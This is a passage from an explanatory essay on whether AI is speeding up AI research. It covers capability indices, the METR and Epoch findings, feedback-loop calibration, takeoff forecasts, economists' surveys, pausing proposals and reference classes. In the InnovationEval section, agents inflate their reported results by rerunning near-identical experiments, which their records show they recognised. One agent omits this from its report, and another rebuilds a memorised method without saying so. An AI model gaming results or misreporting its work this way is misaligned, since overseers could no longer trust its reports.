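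The size of the speed-up also depends on when one thinks it began. Researchers often measure general AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's estimates of its own progress on this index. If the change came with the model Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, nearly twice as fast. If it came with the next version, Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than four times as fast. The second estimate is based on only a few months of data.

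The pace of progress can also double for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which people had developed with little help from AI. METR compared the latest progress with a period after this earlier change, so reasoning models can't account for all of the new speed-up. Some other new method might explain part of it.

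A real doubling, if it lasted, would be a discontinuity in the sense of a change in growth rate. It would not show that AI research had become self-sustaining, because people still direct the work and compute supply is still growing quickly.

### Fixed goals and new methods

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

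In another experiment, agents running on Claude worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

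Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests something closer to invention. Agents must find a new way of training language models that works as well as one people recently discovered (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper that introduced it. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on.

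Fable 5 found no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and left out gains from repeating nearly identical runs. Even the remaining gain seemed to come from copying older methods.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated almost the same training run many times, so that chance alone would eventually produce a better score, and their records show that they recognised this. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out. A research manager would have to check everything such agents produced, which would use up some of the human time they are supposed to save.

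Owen and Bye's other results suggest that the agents lacked more than the idea. The newer GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised the paper during training, and it partly rebuilt the human method without saying so, but it still did not match the original. Fable 5 also failed to match it when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

InnovationEval covers only one invention, and the comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough to publish. Most human attempts to find a better training method presumably fail. A fairer test would give several human teams the same baseline and the same 3,000 hours, and count how many came close to the published result.

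In a broader test, Epoch AI graded six recent models on its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system that has to judge its own progress.

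AI models' research judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor decision and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had decided poorly, the results don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, but they are a fair comparison between models.

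### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate whether AI research is already speeding itself up. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. A point is a fairly small step, such as the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

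The calculation starts from the finding that doubling the compute used in training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They also set the returns to research effort at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have been tripling each year. At that value, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last. So for efficiency to keep doubling at the same pace, the 4.5 points gained from each doubling must double research productivity, or raise it by about 15 percent per point, continuously compounded.

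They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as they said in the survey, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent, since $1.09^{16}$ is roughly 4. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of software makes research nearly 50 percent more productive, about half the gain required.

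Both figures change a great deal under other plausible assumptions:

| Assumptions | Gain needed per point | Actual gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As in Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 9% |
| Staff only twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Software efficiency rising tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Both changes | 7% | 4% |

The tenfold rate is a published estimate for all software improvements together, which Cunningham and colleagues mention but don't use. With that figure alone, AI research would already be past the threshold. But the inputs to research may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the gain needed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months.

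The 9 percent figure has problems. It combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8. It also treats staff productivity as the whole of research effort, but research needs compute for experiments too, so the true gain is probably smaller. The index also misses some of what matters. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on it, yet Epoch AI found them 17 percentage points apart on its own work.

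The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year in which AI became more useful for research. Suppose the first 10 points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times. The recent gain would then be about 16 percent per point, just above the threshold, although the average was far below it. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

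The calibration can't settle whether AI research has become self-sustaining. It is most useful for suggesting that companies measure how much more research the same staff get done with each new model. An experiment that gave some teams the new model and others the old one would be better evidence than another survey.

### Little sign of a break in the wider economy

Software companies were among the first to use AI heavily, so we might expect its effect on products to appear there first. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

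Amdahl's law could explain the difference. If coding makes up 36 percent of the work of releasing a program and becomes 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by only 30 percent, because the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and testing it with customers, takes as long as before. Downloads are also limited by the time people have to use programs, which doesn't increase when companies produce more of them.

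The change is too small to see in the economy as a whole. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. That is close to the long-run growth rate of American income per person. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine-tenths said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

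People who expect slow diffusion predicted roughly this, and deserve credit. But it is weak evidence against the argument about research AI, because people still do essential parts of research. The economic figures do count against the prediction that excellent performance in a few fields would quickly raise productivity everywhere.

### Many thresholds instead of one

As of 2026, AI has proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics, but it can't reliably reproduce a training method when given the paper that describes it. These results fit badly with how Good and many later writers discussed human-level AI, as if it would arrive on a particular date.

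Models' abilities are also uneven within each field. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people on optimisation problems in AI research, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Mathematicians choose questions and invent concepts as well as find proofs, and the 722 manuscripts mostly tested the ability to find proofs.

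It is hard to tell when AI passes a threshold, even one defined in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such judgements may become more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

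Human-level research AI remains a useful definition, because the last tasks that need people can hold back all the others. But its arrival would complete a process that is already happening field by field. As soon as AI can do the work of one field, people can run many copies of it there, even if it cannot do anything else. Mathematicians can already run thousands of copies on separate problems, while biologists must wait for an AI that can also manage experiments.

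The consequences of passing the human level also differ by field. A better theorem prover can greatly speed up mathematics, but most new theorems don't help anyone build a better theorem prover. If AI passed the human level only in mathematics, a burst of results might follow and then slow down as the easier problems ran out. But if AI took over nearly all of AI research, progress in that field could begin to speed itself up before AI could do all kinds of research at a human level.

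## How the expected course of events would change

Some forecasters expect a century of technological progress within ten years. Others expect AI to add about half a percentage point a year to American economic growth. They disagree partly about when AI will be able to do research, but more about what would happen if it could.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. Together, these trends would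 let companies run 25 times as many copies of a given model each year, a growth rate of 2,400 percent, or 600 times that of human research effort.

They then suppose that these trends continue until AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, which they call parity. If AI's contribution grows 25-fold a year, it would be only 4 percent of the human contribution a year before parity, and easy to overlook. A year after parity, it would be 25 times the human contribution. Total research effort would roughly double in the year before parity and grow 13-fold in the year after, even though AI's contribution grew at the same rate in both years.

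MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much AI research effort could grow over a decade. They allow for 10,000 times as much computing power for training, 10,000 times as much for running models, and a 1,000-fold gain from better training methods. Multiplied together, these give a 100-billion-fold increase, or slightly more than tenfold a year. This scenario leaves out any feedback from AI improving its own software, so their forecast doesn't require the returns to research effort to be above 1. They think there is a roughly even chance that such feedback would speed up progress, in which case the increase could be 100,000 times larger still.

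Jones's equation gives a rough estimate of how much extra effort it would take to fit a century of discoveries into a decade. At 4 percent a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold over a century. To make the same discoveries ten times as fast with a lambda of 0.5, the world would need a hundred times as much effort at every stage, or 5,000 times today's level by the end. With a lambda of 0.25, it would need 500,000 times today's level. Even if AI's effort had to grow a thousandfold to reach parity, the remaining growth would be more than enough.

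Hardware may grow more slowly than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the power capacity of the world's largest data centres to rise 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2030. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would multiply computing power by 244 over the same six years. To match that, more efficient chips and a larger share of data centres for AI would together have to supply a further factor of more than 90. But the argument has such a wide margin that slower hardware growth would probably only delay the result.

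The argument depends much more on how well AI effort can replace human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's effort by the number of human researchers working remotely who would contribute as much. If AI reached parity by being very good at half of research and useless at the rest, 25 times as many copies would add much less than 25 times the effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slow experiments to hold back particle physics and drug development more than mathematics or computer science.

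### AI 2027's forecast of a one-year takeoff

Kokotajlo and Lifland made a more precise forecast for AI research alone. They set out four milestones, from an AI that outperforms the best human coders to one far better than the best person at every cognitive task. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long people would need to cross it without AI's help or any increase in training compute. They then estimated how much AI would speed up that work:

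| Milestone | Median date (80 percent range) | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 times | 95 years |
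| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 times | |

At a steady 25 times the human pace, 19 years of research would take about nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is about four months, because the speed-up rises towards 250 times during that period. On their central figures, AI does research in 13 months that would take humans 118 years.

The medians make the forecast look more definite than it is. For the last gap, the range for people working alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 the forecasters added a note that they had relied heavily on intuition because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The starting date was also an assumption. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, later explained that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely for human-level AI, but that their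 medians were somewhat later.

### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its forecasts later, then earlier again. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. By about the start of 2026, he did not expect even an "automated coder" until early 2032. This slightly easier milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported that Lifland's median had moved to mid-2030 and his own from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

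*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows where such dates come from with a simple calculation. If AI makes coders twice as fast, the gain is one extra coder's worth of work for each coder. The forecasters assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was twofold, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If coders were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, it would take only 13 months, so uncertainty about the current speed-up, which is poorly measured, can move the forecast by eight months.

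The same update slowed what happens next in the group's model. According to the AI Futures Project, earlier versions left out the fact that a company has to train a model before it benefits from many software improvements.

METR then found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In even the most aggressive version of their model, made less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them,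 had given a 50 percent chance of reaching it before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The forecasters tried several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 when the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched METR's finding. These dates roughly agree, but nearly all the methods depend on Anthropic's records, its employees' opinions or METR's estimate for that one company, so the dates could all be wrong if those sources are misleading. The model's predictions were far off for three months of progress and may also be wrong for the next twelve, though its latest error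 was to predict too little progress.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a less detailed forecast in May 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he saw a better than 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Someone could tell such a system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so without help. Clark expects progress to speed up, but his milestone doesn't require that, since an AI that took two years to build a slightly better successor would meet it.

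Axios also called the announcement a "positioning play", and company leaders do have reasons to exaggerate. But when Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress, he found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected much too little progress. Accuracy over a year or so may not help us choose between long-range forecasts, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

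### Economists who expect fast AI and modest growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

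Doubts about AI do not explain these answers. In the fastest of the survey's three scenarios for progress by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, is as cheap and reliable as people are today, and can do years of research in months or even days. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, and gave a 61 percent chance to either this or a moderate scenario in which AI can partly run a laboratory. When asked to assume the fastest scenario, they still gave a median forecast of only 3.5 percent growth a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives an 80 percent range of 1.0 to 7.0 percent for growth in 2050.

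Many economists accept something close to human-level research AI but still don't expect explosive growth. Some pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, the time it takes to build power stations, or that no rich country has ever sustained double-digit growth. Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve.

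However, the survey's fastest scenario covers only *most* tasks, so the remaining ones could still limit growth. The 3.5 percent figure is therefore good evidence of what economists expect from very extensive automation, but weaker evidence of what they would expect from AI that could do everything.

Published economic models differ for a similar reason. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the Wharton Budget Model's estimate that it will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 points a year over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year. After ten years, Acemoglu's figure would make productivity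 about 0.7 percent higher than otherwise, while Korinek's would make it more than five times as high as at the start. Acemoglu counts the tasks that AI can profitably take over soon, while Korinek assumes AI that outperforms the vast majority of workers, so both could be right about the cases they describe.

### Faster AI without a transformed world

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to separate faster AI progress from its consequences. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which counts both more computing power and better methods. The median expert gave this tripling of the pace a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

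The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5 percent. On this question, the two groups disagreed mostly about what AI would be able to do.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects on the world. The experts' median forecast was above 18 percent for each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, did not close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and also expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such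 large changes.

METR acknowledges that eighteen people are too few to represent anyone else, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But the result fits the larger survey of economists. In both cases, evidence that AI was speeding up AI research would resolve only part of the disagreement. METR later found a doubling at Anthropic, which makes a tripling before 2029 look more likely than the superforecasters thought but provides little evidence about energy use.

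### The order of events and the time to react

If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 taking place in the ten years after 1925. People would walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the project to build it began. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the United States would have made a very different and riskier choice if forced to decide within 24 hours.

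If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would still think at the same speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official procedures would also take as long as before. The American drug regulator, for example, must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and technology would change as much in those 15 days as it does in five months now.

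Uneven acceleration could also change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose mathematicians would normally take 20 years to break a widely used form of encryption, and replacing it everywhere takes ten. The replacement would be finished ten years before the attack arrived. If mathematics became ten times as fast but replacing equipment did not, the attack would arrive after two years, and the world would be exposed for eight years. Medicine might end up with many more promising drugs than anyone could test. Clark told Axios that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates, and he wants them widened in advance.

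Some employees of AI companies also worry that there may be too little time to react. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

### What a few months are worth

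Suppose one company is three months ahead of another on the same path. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-month lead will amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A lead that now gives a company a slightly better product could then give it much stronger cyberattacks or defences. This assumes that the second company can't copy the first. If it can steal the model, even a very large lead could disappear almost immediately.

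Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a lead of a few months. This advantage would matter more as AI took over research, because a country with nine times the compute could run about nine times as many artificial researchers. With a lambda of 0.5, it would make discoveries three times as fast as its rival. If it paused for three months while its rival kept going, it could restore its lead in about six weeks. That makes a short pause look much less dangerous, as long as American companies don't waste the advantage by duplicating one another's work while China pools its chips.

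A short pause may also achieve very little. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the real effect would be slightly larger. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use better methods when training starts.

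Delaying the *use* of new AI models has a larger effect in the same forecasting model. If a company waited 14 days before using each new AI model for research, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 percent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

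These estimates are only as reliable as the model, which did not predict the speed-up METR found. If AI research depended on large training runs more than the model assumes, a six-week delay to one of them would set research back by much more than three days. The estimates are more reliable as a ranking, in which a single late training run matters less than a lasting cut in the compute or AI labour used for research.

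### Where the forecasts would first differ

The forecasts could all look plausible for another year or two, because even the most dramatic ones begin with changes inside a few companies. They would differ first in these ways:

| Assumption | Predicted path | First observable difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research and experiments hold it back little (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Superintelligence about a year after AI takes over coding | Software efficiency doubles faster each time, without faster growth in chips or staff |
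| AI can replace researchers in most fields, and companies can run many times more of it each year (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | A century of technological progress in under ten years, with slow experiments holding back some fields | Useful discoveries multiply outside AI, first in fields that need few experiments |
| AI research speeds up, but physical limits and human decisions slow its effects (many superforecasters) | Much better AI, with few sudden changes elsewhere | AI progress triples in pace while world energy use stays near its trend |
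| Adoption and tasks that still need people limit the gains (many economists) | Growth of about 2.5 percent a year, or 3.5 percent if AI advances very fast | AI outperforms people at most tasks for years before national productivity rises much |

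## How to forecast when a long trend may break

To forecast how research AI will affect growth, we need to estimate when it will arrive and what will happen if it does. If we ignore breaks with other causes, the chance of a break is the chance that research AI arrives multiplied by the chance that its arrival causes a break.

Suppose Anna thinks human-level research AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and a 25 percent chance of causing explosive growth if it does. Ben thinks it has a 25 percent chance of arriving by then, and an 80 percent chance of causing explosive growth if it does. Both put the combined chance at 20 percent, so that figure alone doesn't show that they disagree. If they then see a new model and become certain that research AI will arrive by 2050, Anna's combined estimate rises to 25 percent and Ben's to 80 percent.

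Extending past trends in computing power, the price of running a model and the share of research tasks that AI can do can help us forecast when human-level research AI will arrive. Past trends are much less help with what happens afterwards, because no past economy could manufacture researchers. Growth over the past two centuries depended on human researchers, so if we extend that trend, we assume that replacing them would make no difference. To forecast growth after research AI arrives, we need a model of what causes growth, such as Jones's equation, and estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much slow experiments hold research back.

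### Watching the thermometer

Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, compares this kind of forecasting to heating water. Water at 66°C isn't bubbling, but if it has already warmed from 21°C, we can predict that it will boil at 100°C. In January 2020 few people had COVID-19, but some observers foresaw overflowing hospitals because cases were growing so fast. Climatologists likewise forecast temperatures from greenhouse gas emissions instead of just extending the temperature record.

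The comparison also shows why it is harder to forecast what happens after the threshold than when we will reach it. We can use a thermometer to predict roughly when water will reach 100°C. The water then stays at 100°C and turns to steam, even though the heat under the pan hasn't changed. Someone who had never seen anything boil and extended the earlier readings would expect 110°C a few minutes later. We can predict this change because people have boiled water before, but nobody has yet run an economy past the point where AI can do all its research.

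Even forecasting when human-level AI will arrive requires a way to measure progress. Forecasters can project when the world's population will reach ten billion because they agree on how to count people, but Karnofsky found no scale of AI ability that experts would all accept. He adds that a child's progress would be just as hard to judge if we didn't already know how people mature. Without that knowledge, nothing about an eight-year-old would show that she is a third of the way to being able to make an important scientific discovery.

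Parts of Karnofsky's 2021 essay are now out of date. He gave PASTA a chance of more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, but some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. His odds were similar to those from a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers, which he already thought was weak evidence. The survey's median date was about 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but about 2138 for the automation of every occupation. The researchers also expected machines to automate AI research in about 2104, more than forty years after the date they gave for machines that could do every task.

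AI already proves theorems and writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so forecasters can extend trends in research work itself. Karnofsky also thought AI might show few signs of scientific ability until shortly before it could do all of science, for example if it matched the minds of insects, then mice, then monkeys. He was closer with another possibility, that AI would first do tasks that take a person one second, then ten seconds, and so on. METR now measures progress in much this way, though experts still don't agree on one scale.

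A trend may also flatten before it reaches the threshold. Many quantities follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and later levels off at a ceiling. In the standard version, a quantity at 1 percent of its ceiling still grows at 99 percent of its original rate, and at 10 percent it grows at 90 percent. With noisy data, we could easily miss such a small slowdown.

Assuming an S-curve is risky too. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a forecast by Theodore Modis, a critic of predictions of endless exponential growth. He fitted an S-curve to data from the early 2000s and expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent of people. In the United States it is now about 92 percent. The early part of a curve seldom shows where the ceiling is, so forecasters need some other reason to believe in a particular ceiling.

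### What we could still predict after the threshold

If Vinge was right that we must discard all our models at the singularity, we could forecast when research AI will arrive but not what would follow. Sceptics couldn't predict ordinary growth for that period either.

But some things would stay predictable. A beginner who plays chess against the world champion can't guess the champion's moves, but can be fairly sure who will win. Physical limits would also still apply. Signals could not travel faster than light, and no engine could turn all its heat into work.

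Some steps would still have to happen in order. A company can't run AI on chips that no factory has made yet. Doctors can't directly observe the effects of taking a drug for ten years until someone has done so. We can therefore predict, without knowing anything about the drugs, that designs for new ones would accumulate sooner than evidence about their long-term effects.

Incentives would stay partly predictable. If an AI researcher does the same work as a person for a tenth of the cost, companies will want to run more of them, though a law or a shortage of chips could prevent it. Vinge himself relied on incentives, as Fisher and Severini point out, when he argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first because the advantages would be so great. But incentives would be a much worse guide if AI systems pursued goals their owners had not given them.

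The content of discoveries would be hardest to predict, because anyone who could describe next year's discoveries in detail would already have made them. This is true of human science too. It would also be hard to predict who would control the new technology, or how governments would respond to several decades' worth of inventions in a few years.

Vinge's limit is therefore more convincing for minds far beyond ours than for a large number of human-level researchers. At first, such researchers might mostly do more of what scientists already do, which we could roughly forecast. Those forecasts would become less reliable as the researchers improved their own designs.

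### Choosing past cases for comparison

A family planning a new kitchen might add up the time for each job and expect to finish in six weeks. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case. If they ask their neighbours and learn that most of their kitchens took twelve weeks, they have an outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases. The outside view often corrects for optimism, but someone has to choose the reference class, the set of cases that count as similar.

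One possible comparison for research AI is with past technologies. Very few of them have noticeably changed the growth rate of the whole economy, and sudden jumps are rare even in narrower measures. But none of those technologies could take over research.

Changes of growth regime are closer to what we want to predict, but there are only two, and the forecast depends on how we measure time. Hanson's series covers about two million years and includes both changes, the first to farming and the second to industry. If such changes happen at a steady rate per year, the chance of one in the next 25 years is about 1 in 40,000. But the economy has doubled only about 26 times in that period. If changes happen at a steady rate per doubling, the chance of one during the next doubling, which takes 23 years at 3 percent growth, is about 1 in 13.

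Failed predictions of upheaval are a good reason to distrust people who extend a curve to infinity. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had earlier extrapolated from the growth of coal mining, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Von Foerster's date for an infinite population, 13 November 2026, has also passed. A sceptic may want to judge new predictions of upheaval by these failures, but we can't work out from a list of failures alone how often such predictions come true. A fair list would also include successes, such as the early warnings about COVID-19, and failed predictions that a trend would level off.

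Vinge compares the arrival of such AI to the arrival of humans, who transformed the planet far faster than evolution had changed it. That may be the only earlier case in which a new kind of mind began to produce technology. With only one case, we can't tell how often such an arrival has a large effect. That change also took a very long time by human standards, so we can't use it to judge whether AI would change the world in two years or two hundred.

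Critics say people can choose whichever reference class gives the answer they already wanted. One reply is to use several and see how much the choice matters. Suppose we judge that new technologies imply a 1 percent chance of explosive growth, past predictions of upheaval 2 percent, growth regimes 8 percent and the arrival of humans 50 percent. The average is about 15 percent, but it falls below 4 percent if we leave out the arrival of humans. Nearly all of the dispute in this example is therefore about whether the arrival of AI would be like the arrival of a new kind of mind, which averaging can't settle.

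Another reply is to choose cases that share the relevant causes. If past technologies left growth unchanged because people still had to do the research, they are poor guides to a technology that removes this limit. This reply is good, but it relies on the inside view, because we need a theory of growth to decide which causes are relevant. The outside view can give us a starting estimate and make us more cautious, but it can't replace the argument about research.

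### Who has to prove their case?

Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society have a heavy burden of proof. They must show that intelligence without biology is possible and that we could recognise it, that history works in much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. To hold the strongest version of their view, these people must also be certain about all of this.

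This is a fair criticism of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who traces a law of accelerating progress back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our destiny. The argument about research AI requires only that AI keeps improving until it can do research, and that the extra labour speeds up research enough. Other technologies don't all have to follow exponential curves. Nobody has to recognise "real" intelligence either, because research AI is defined by the work it can do and its cost.

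One doubt that Fisher and Severini cite has also weakened since they wrote. Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI trained on human behaviour would not outperform people on tasks that lack good information about the right answer. This may still be true of management. But in mathematics, where computers can check answers, AI has proved results that people had failed to prove for more than a century.

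The burden of proof changes when people state probabilities. Someone who gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance doesn't have to prove that it will happen, while a 0.1 percent forecast is a strong claim that also needs good reasons. How much evidence we should ask for depends on how we plan to use the forecast. People buy fire insurance without proof that their house will burn down, but a government should want much stronger evidence before closing an industry than before asking companies to publish data.

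Fisher and Severini also point out that believing an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. If enough companies and governments think someone is bound to build AI that can do human-level research, they will race to build it first. Forecasters can reduce this risk by saying how their forecast would change if people chose to slow down.

### When the average describes neither future

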